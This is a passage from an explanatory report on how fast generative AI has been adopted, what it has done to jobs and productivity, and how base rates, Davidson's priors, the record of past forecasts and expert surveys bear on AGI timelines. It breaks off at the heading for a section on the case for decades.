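ChatGPT alone has spread far faster than the household trend described earlier would predict. Epoch AI estimates that 30% of Americans were using it weekly about two and a half years after its release, a level that would have taken ten and a half years on that trend. The estimate is rough because Epoch multiplied ChatGPT's worldwide users by the American share of visits to the ChatGPT website. Epoch also estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10%, but that may be too long. Bick and colleagues cite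 a poll from April 2024, 17 months after the launch, in which 18% of American adults were using ChatGPT weekly.

The comparison is still unfair to the older products. Families had to buy a refrigerator or a television, and Epoch chose ChatGPT knowing it had grown exceptionally fast.

### How much people use it

People use AI much less extensively than the adoption figures suggest. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports how three measures from the national survey have changed.

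| Measure | Q3 2024 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

If everyone works 40 hours a week and people who used AI in the past week account for all the assisted hours, AI assisted each user for about six and a half hours a week in the second quarter of 2026 and saved them a little over two. The same calculation for 2024 gives a little over two hours saved. Almost all the growth in total time saved therefore came from having more users, though newcomers who save little could be lowering the average while experienced users save more.

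The survey estimates time saved by asking how much longer people would have needed to do the same work without AI, which is hard to judge. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by 19%. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason not to treat reported savings as measurements.

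According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. In April 2025, Epoch counted only 20 million paid subscriptions among ChatGPT's 500 million users.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 about the tasks they use AI for. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which ones AI helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But among the workers who did a given task, the share who had help from AI exceeded half for fewer than 3% of tasks and exceeded 70% for none.

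Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that AI use ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. Nobody used it for driving trucks. Only 17% of medical secretaries used AI, although a forecast based on their tasks implied 61%. Privacy rules probably limit their use. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted share.

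People doing the same job differed greatly in their use of AI, and their age, education and sex explained little of the difference. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI used it for more of their tasks. People may use AI for more tasks as they learn, or those who find it most useful may start earlier and keep using it.

Companies' records of AI conversations give a different picture of which tasks people use AI for. Software classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. The software usually can't distinguish a lawyer improving a paragraph of a contract from a scientist improving a paragraph of a research report, because it has no data on the user's occupation. The records also exclude people who don't use AI.

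### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of AI use at work in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys and finds that the gap comes mostly from differences in what they count.

| What the figure counts | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Census Bureau | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Bick and colleagues | 41% |
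| Workers whose firm uses large language models | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 78% |

Suppose an economy has nine firms of ten workers each and one firm of 110. If only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 55% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 27.5% of workers use it themselves. All three figures are correct. The American economy is similarly lopsided, because 95% of firms have fewer than 50 workers, while those with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI.

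Survey wording also affects measured AI use. Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", which could include hiring or bookkeeping. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 10% of firms said they used AI under the old question in October 2025, and 17% did when the new one began. By October 2026 the figure was 24%. A chart joining the two series would therefore show a sudden jump caused mostly by the new wording.

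Gallup found in February 2026 that 50% of American employees used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023. This figure counts any use within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Only 28% used AI daily or a few times a week, and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In October, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that a two-year study by Gallup and two other organizations also found weekly use of 28%.

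Differences in their questions can't explain all the disagreement between surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also lists a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues in which AI use at work recently fell, while surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues found it still rising. Continued growth is more likely, since two of the three surveys show it and the Census Bureau's figures for firms are also rising.

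Between May and July 2026, researchers asked executives in seven countries how they expected AI use to change over the next three years. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI. Firms expected to use more machine learning for data processing, and more robots and autonomous vehicles. But in most countries, executives expected fewer firms to be using generative AI, with the largest declines in the United States, Britain and Germany.

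That last result is hard to interpret. Some firms may be disappointed with generative AI, while others may expect to get it inside ordinary software and stop thinking of it as a separate technology. Firms' short-term forecasts have been more reliable. Around 9% told the Census Bureau at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and Allen finds that adoption in June was in line with this.

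### Choosing a start date for AI

All the comparisons so far count generative AI from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Bick and colleagues chose their start dates partly by asking ChatGPT when the first mass-market version of each technology appeared. They count the PC from IBM's 1981 model, but the Apple II and two other popular computers had been on sale since 1977. Counted from 1977, the PC took seven years rather than three to reach 25% of workers, which makes AI's spread at work look much faster than the PC's.

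Esposito and Zhang compared the spread of electricity, PCs, the internet and AI by counting the years from each technology's "first usable product". They chose the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896, the first popular PCs in 1977, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, in 2019. Electric motors supplied only a tenth of American factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened, while AI had reached 45% of workers seven years after GPT-2.

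The next table uses their figures for workers and adds some other possible start dates. AlexNet is the image-recognition network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012, and GPT-3 is the larger model that followed GPT-2.

| Technology | Workers using it | Years from possible start dates |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% in 2026 | 14 (AlexNet, 2012), 7 (GPT-2, 2019), 6 (GPT-3, 2020), 4 (ChatGPT, 2022) |
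| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 32 (ARPANET, 1969), 6 (commercial opening, 1995) |
| PC | 46% in 1993 | 22 (microprocessor, 1971), 16 (first popular models, 1977), 12 (IBM PC, 1981) |

AI spread the fastest if the count begins with ChatGPT, as fast as the internet if it begins with GPT-3, and slightly slower than the internet if it begins with GPT-2. Counted from AlexNet, AI spread more slowly than even the PC did from 1981, but that compares a laboratory result with a product in shops. If every technology is counted from its early breakthrough, AI is again the fastest.

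GPT-2 is a poor match for the Apple II. Anyone who could afford an Apple II could use it at home, while GPT-2 was mainly useful to programmers and its writing was too unreliable for most jobs. Epoch objects to any start date before about 2020 for similar reasons. ChatGPT's release is the fairest start date for use by the general public, though 2020 is reasonable for firms, which could build products on GPT-3.

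AI has spread through workplaces faster than the PC on any fair comparison. Its lead over the internet is much less certain. Reported internet use at work rose from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001, and some of that jump may come from changes in the surveys.

Defining AI more broadly would make a bigger difference than any of these dates. Epoch cites a claim that before the current wave of generative AI, Google was using transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in a search engine with billions of users. Those users hadn't chosen to use AI, and most would not have mentioned it in a survey.

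### Whether adoption has been ordinary

Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that people have taken up generative AI in an entirely normal way, "boring even". Vinsel, who studies technology, bases this view on decades of sociological research showing that adoption depends on information and learning. A few early users show others what a new tool can do, and the others try it and keep it if it helps. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they trust their own experience more and stop using products that disappoint them. Vinsel does think AI has uses, and says we already know that it helps with historical research.

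The surveys support much of this. Younger and better-educated workers were the first to adopt generative AI in 2024, as they were with the PC in 1984. College graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use each technology. The main difference is that men were more likely to use AI, while women had been more likely to use computers because so many worked as secretaries. There is also evidence that experienced users find more uses for AI, which fits Vinsel's emphasis on learning.

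But Vinsel also says that most people adopt new technologies slowly, once their usefulness is obvious, which does not describe the first two years after ChatGPT. Overall use later rose from 44.6% to 61.8% in 21 months. If everyone will eventually use generative AI, the logistic formula gives a b of about 0.4 for this later period, so going from 10% to 90% would take about 11 years. If the ceiling is 80% of adults, going from 10% to 90% of that ceiling would take about eight. Van den Bulte estimated about seven years for a household product of 1980.

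Growth since 2024 has therefore been ordinary, but initial uptake was unusually fast. A logistic curve fitted to the recent figures misses that surge. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve would put use at 10% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. Vinsel's description fits the slower process of integrating AI into daily work better than it fits the initial rush to try it.

### Use around the world

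ChatGPT reached users in many countries almost immediately, but AI use still varies enormously between countries. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person.

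| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Australia | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

The average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India, and use was generally higher in richer countries. In India, more than half of use was for computer programming, compared with about a third worldwide, which suggests that Claude had not spread far beyond technical workers there. These figures cover only one company's chatbot, and people in poorer countries may prefer others. Still, Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for older technologies. The delay before technologies reached poor countries shrank over time, but they remained less heavily used there.

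Factors other than income also influence AI adoption. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Worker and firm characteristics explained an important part of these differences. Adoption was also closely linked to how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged workers to use AI.

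### Effects on jobs and pay

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of AI on earnings or working hours in Danish administrative records. Their estimates rule out changes of more than 2% two years after adoption.

American studies of particular groups have found larger changes. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment through workers' online profiles, put the gap at 20% by August 2026, and at 7% for workers of all ages.

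These findings do not necessarily contradict the Danish ones, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. But AI may not have caused the whole American decline. Employment in computer systems design, the industry most exposed to language models, has been falling since late 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT. Something else must have started that decline, even if AI has since made it worse.

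Esposito and Zhang looked for effects of AI on jobs across 72 American industries up to early 2026. Existing workplaces lost slightly more jobs in industries more exposed to language models, but the difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance. In their economic model, a sudden improvement in AI would have cut paid working hours by about 4.6%, which the data rule out. The same improvement spread over seven years would cut them by at most 0.23%, too little to detect. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence against a large, sudden loss of jobs, but not against a gradual one.

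AI may also be creating work that payroll figures miss. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can do more of the work. Many of these firms are small and may have no employees yet.

Workers report modest changes from AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found in November that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), users also reported gains in speed and creativity, but they were more likely to have good jobs already.

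### Effects on productivity

In the survey, time saved by AI rose by 0.6 percentage points in a little under two years. If workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have added roughly a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. This is close to steam's peak contribution in Britain, but well below computing's in the late 1990s. The true figure could be lower, because some people will have used the time to finish early. It could also be higher, because the survey does not count improvements in the quality of work or tasks that AI does unsupervised.

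Bick and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* that productivity has grown faster in recent years in industries with higher AI adoption, and that the difference is similar in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI was the cause. The industries that use it most, such as finance and professional services, may have been improving faster for other reasons.

Official figures could also understate the gains, because they may miss some of the work firms are doing to reorganize around AI, as in the productivity J-curve. Nobody can yet tell how much that work will be worth.

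## Base rates and the record of past technology forecasts

Forecasters who know little about a case often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a chosen set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 3 of 100 similar dams failed within 50 years, 3% is a sensible first guess for the chance that a new dam will fail in its first 50 years. This method doesn't work for something that has never happened, because its frequency so far is zero, and past failed attempts don't prove that success is impossible.

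The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem by dividing the past into equal trials. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n trials with s successes, the chance of success on the next one is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After n trials with no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one a success and one a failure, and taking the fraction that succeeded.

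### The choice of clock

Farming and industry are two transformations in about 12,000 years, or 1,200 decades. If each decade is treated as a trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/1,202 chance, or about 0.25%, of another transformation in the next decade.

But far more people are alive now than in most of those decades. In Kremer's model each person has the same chance of inventing something, which suggests counting people instead of years. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that roughly 108 billion people have been born since farming began, and about 1.3 billion more will be born in the next decade. If each 1.3 billion births counts as one trial, there have been about 83 trials so far, and the chance rises to 3/85, or 3.5%.

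Counting births gives a lot of weight to people who died in childhood. Counting years lived avoids this. Kremer's population series, extended to the present, implies that people have lived about 1.4 trillion years in total since 10,000 BC. The next decade will add about 86 billion. If each trial is that size, the past contains only 16 trials, and the chance is 3/18, or 17%.

Output and research are even more concentrated in recent times. World output has recently doubled about every 20 years, so output over the next decade should be roughly a third of all output since 10,000 BC. If research effort keeps growing by 4.3% a year, the American average since 1930, the next decade's research will equal about half of all earlier research.

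| Unit counted | Past total divided by the next decade's total | Chance of a transformation in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Births | 83 | 3.5% |
| Years lived | 16 | 17% |
| Output | 3 | 60% |
| Research | 2 | 75% |

The last two figures are hard to believe. They rest on only two or three trials, so the imaginary trials that Laplace's rule adds count for almost as much as all of history. The output clock also fits the past badly. Only about a seventh of all output since 10,000 BC came before 1750, so if transformations were equally likely for each unit of output, the chance of both transformations coming that early would be about 2%. If they were equally likely for each year lived, the chance would be about one in four, because about half of all years lived came before 1750.

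On average, there has been one transformation for every 6,000 calendar years, every 54 billion births and every 700 billion years of human life. At today's birth rate and population, 54 billion births would take about 400 years, and 700 billion years of human life would take a little over 80. People who expect the next transformation to take centuries rather than millennia are therefore, in effect, measuring time by something like births rather than calendar years.

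The starting point also matters, because beginning the count with farming, one of the two events, makes transformations look more frequent than they were. If the count begins 300,000 years ago, the figure based on calendar years falls by a factor of 25, to 0.01%. The figure based on years lived falls only from 17% to about 12%, because so few people were alive before farming.

### Davidson's priors for AI

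In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without achieving AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

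Davidson rejected that answer because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The ten-year figure also rises to 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year. He replaced the rule with a more general one:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how slowly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson usually kept v at 1 but preferred an N of about 300. With those values, the chance is 1/300 in the first year and 1/364 after 64 failures, which gives a 4% chance by 2036.

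In this model, decades of failure are only weak evidence against AGI, because someone who starts with a probability of 1/300 would expect them. A forecast well below 5% has to come mainly from believing, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

To choose N, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
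|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class is based on 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The second assumes two past transformations and weights each year by how much technology improved that year. The third is a check against predicting too many breakthroughs at once. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

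Davidson then changed the definition of a trial. In one version, a trial occurs each time the total years of work by AI researchers grow by 1%. In another, a trial occurs each time the computing power used for the largest AI system grows by 1%. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much effort AGI would take. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 under each definition.

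| Clock | Low | Central | High | High, starting around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The second and third clocks give higher chances because AI research and computing power were growing unusually fast, so a few years contained many trials.

He also considered the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies. With N at 100 and a start in 5000 BC, the chance by 2036 is 0.2% if every year counts equally. It is 4 to 5% if years count in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress. With those weights, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as much as 139 to 220 modern years.

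Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (range 1 to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5 to 35%). He weighted all three clocks equally and started with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

No AI system yet clearly meets Davidson's definition, so the years since 2020 count as more failures. He calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain.

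Most other evidence, by contrast, has shifted toward earlier arrival. In 2021 Davidson listed scientific research among the tasks at which AI was not close to matching people, and AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI spent more than that on GPT-4, which it released in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved to earlier dates.

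Davidson left out what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what AI researchers expected. He meant the result as a starting point to adjust with that evidence. This made sense when the direct evidence was thin and disputed. But his 8% is now a poor estimate of the chance by 2036, because it ignores most of what people have learned about AI since he made it.

It is also too early to tell whether 8% was a good estimate at the time. The deadline is ten years away, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence about whether the probability was right. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting in general lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to check forecasters' accuracy.

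The choice of reference classes is another weakness. The 11 research efforts are on the list because they succeeded, and Davidson could correct for this only by judgment. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Most of those remain unfulfilled after thousands of years, so starting from them would give a much lower probability. Davidson called all his arguments for N "fairly weak".

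A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the model, raises a more basic objection, that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson's answer is that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. He also tried a version in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After about 50 years of research, its yearly probabilities of AGI were within a factor of two of the original's. This is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but the forecaster still has to choose N.

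### Scoring old forecasts

The base rate for technology forecasts is how often past ones came true. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) scored 435 that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spaceflight. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020.

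| Study | What counted as success | Share successful | Timing of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Eight experts rated it a good prediction, on average | About 45% | Too early, or wrong altogether |
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the forecast's time span | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Too early as often as too late |
| Mullins | The same | 35% | Too early as often as too late |
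| Kott and Perconti | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit | Not measured |

The success rates differ so much partly because the studies defined success differently. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, so a technology that arrived 15 years sooner than predicted still counted. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count important technologies the forecasters had failed to predict.

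#### Kahn and Wiener's list

The experts gave their highest ratings to forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. A forecast that something will happen by a deadline can be wrong only by being too optimistic, so Albright's results can't show whether forecasters generally expect change too soon.

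Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident about their main list of innovations. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind it. They also gave odds as high as 5 to 1, or 83%, for innovations on a second, "less likely" list, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely than that. Some items were too vague to score well, and nobody knows how other experts in 1967 would have done, but even a generous scorer would struggle to raise the main list's score from 45% to 83%.

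#### Timing and method

Mullins found similar success rates for shorter- and longer-range forecasts: 34% for those ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one, so similar success rates mean that longer-range forecasts had larger errors in years.

The finding that forecasts were too early as often as too late also needs care, because timing errors can be calculated only for events that have happened. This leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts. The same right-censoring affects adoption lags.

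Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. One of them was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. The gap may therefore reflect the quality of that study more than the ability of experts in general. More usefully, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

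#### Why computing was easier

In several studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication came true, and no other field did better than 50%. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and armor. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This is some reason to trust AI forecasts more than the average technology forecast, at least where they rely on similar trends.

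### Possible and widely used

Many of these forecasts were about whether a technology would exist, which is easier to predict than whether people would use it. Mullins gives the example that a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was correct, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong.

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts on whether a technology existed, not whether armies had adopted it, because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. That is a fair test of engineering forecasts, but their 76% accuracy figure doesn't measure how well anyone can predict adoption. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay makes a similar point about Kahn and Wiener's work. Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by 1998, but people didn't want them.

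The social effects of technology seem to be even harder to predict. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical experts did little better than other people. A forecaster might therefore be right about when AI will be able to do a job but badly wrong about when employers will use it, or what will happen to the people who did the job before.

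### Moore's and Wright's laws

Costs are among the easiest things to forecast about a technology. Researchers have extended Moore's law from computer chips to any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost = c × e^(−m × t)

Here t is time in years, m is the speed of the decline and c is the starting cost. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on experience instead:

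cost = c × X^(−w)

X is the total number of units ever produced, measured relative to the starting total. If w is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20%.

The two laws are hard to tell apart. If total production grows at a steady rate g, then X equals e^(g × t), and Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m equal to w × g. They give different forecasts only when that growth rate changes. A subsidy that doubles production should make costs fall faster under Wright's law, but not under Moore's.

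Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for predicting technology costs on 62 technologies, using earlier data to predict later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws usually erred in the same direction, so comparing their forecasts does little to reveal errors in either.

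Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. Two kinds of error build up. The shocks accumulate, and the average itself is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of past years. If shocks in different years are unrelated, the variance of the error is proportional to:

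h + h²/k

Here h is the number of years ahead being forecast, and k is the number of past yearly changes used. With five past changes, the result is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about three times as large for the longer forecast. When Farmer and Lafond also allowed for related shocks, the errors for very different technologies followed a single pattern.

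These tests probably make technology look more predictable than it is, because people rarely keep decades of cost data on products that failed. They also cover only costs. In 1980, nobody could have predicted when solar power would spread from a good forecast of panel prices alone, because that also depended on rival fuels and subsidies. For AI, the equivalent forecast is the price of computing. Forecasters can use it to help predict how large future AI systems will be, but they still have to judge what systems of that size will be able to do and how quickly people will adopt them.

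## Forecasts of how soon AI will change society

Forecasting when AI will change society means estimating both when AI will be able to do a given kind of work and how long society will then take to change. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

A person can be good at forecasting AI technology and bad at forecasting its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions of what AI would be like in 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the point about social effects.

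### When AI will match people

AI's progress in mathematics has been faster than many experts expected. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch released the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

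The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. A year before the proof, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported 339 experts' estimates of the chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median was 60%, with a quarter of the experts at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. A 60% chance over 15 years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year, and AI did it in the first year. This was not a single lucky result, since OpenAI had already solved another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions in September.

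Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof at once. Forecasts of AI's scores on other tests, made about a year ahead, have been closer, though they also tended to be low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath as a whole, and the best score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test they expected 62%, and the best score was 82%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

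METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Tetlock and Karger panel's median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before that survey round closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

#### How the dates have moved

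AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues note that the site's definition is easier to meet than most.

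The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May survey of the same panel. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

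| Forecasters | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, easier definition | About 2033 |
| AI Futures Project survey | For 2025 | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | 2047 |

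Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The questions and the people were different in 2023, so the panel's median date of 2050 does not mean that experts have become more cautious since then. That date also assumes that AGI arrives. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it does, the middle half of the probability fell between 2039 and 2065. Multiplying the median 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

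One reason for caution about these surveys is a pattern Sarma and colleagues describe, in which forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this pattern is limited, but the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel both gave a median 24 years ahead.

Answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task in 2047, but the same researchers predicted the full automation of all occupations in 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that full automation requires employers to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts defines it as the point when machines "could be built" to do every occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone uses them. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap looks more like inconsistency than a forecast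 of slow adoption.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects much earlier dates. It tracks a milestone called the "automated coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's dates were slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone concerns only one occupation, so it could arrive long before the AGI that the panel forecast.

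The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts directly about AI's effect on society by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to the effect of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Yet the panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, although part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median.

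### The case for decades

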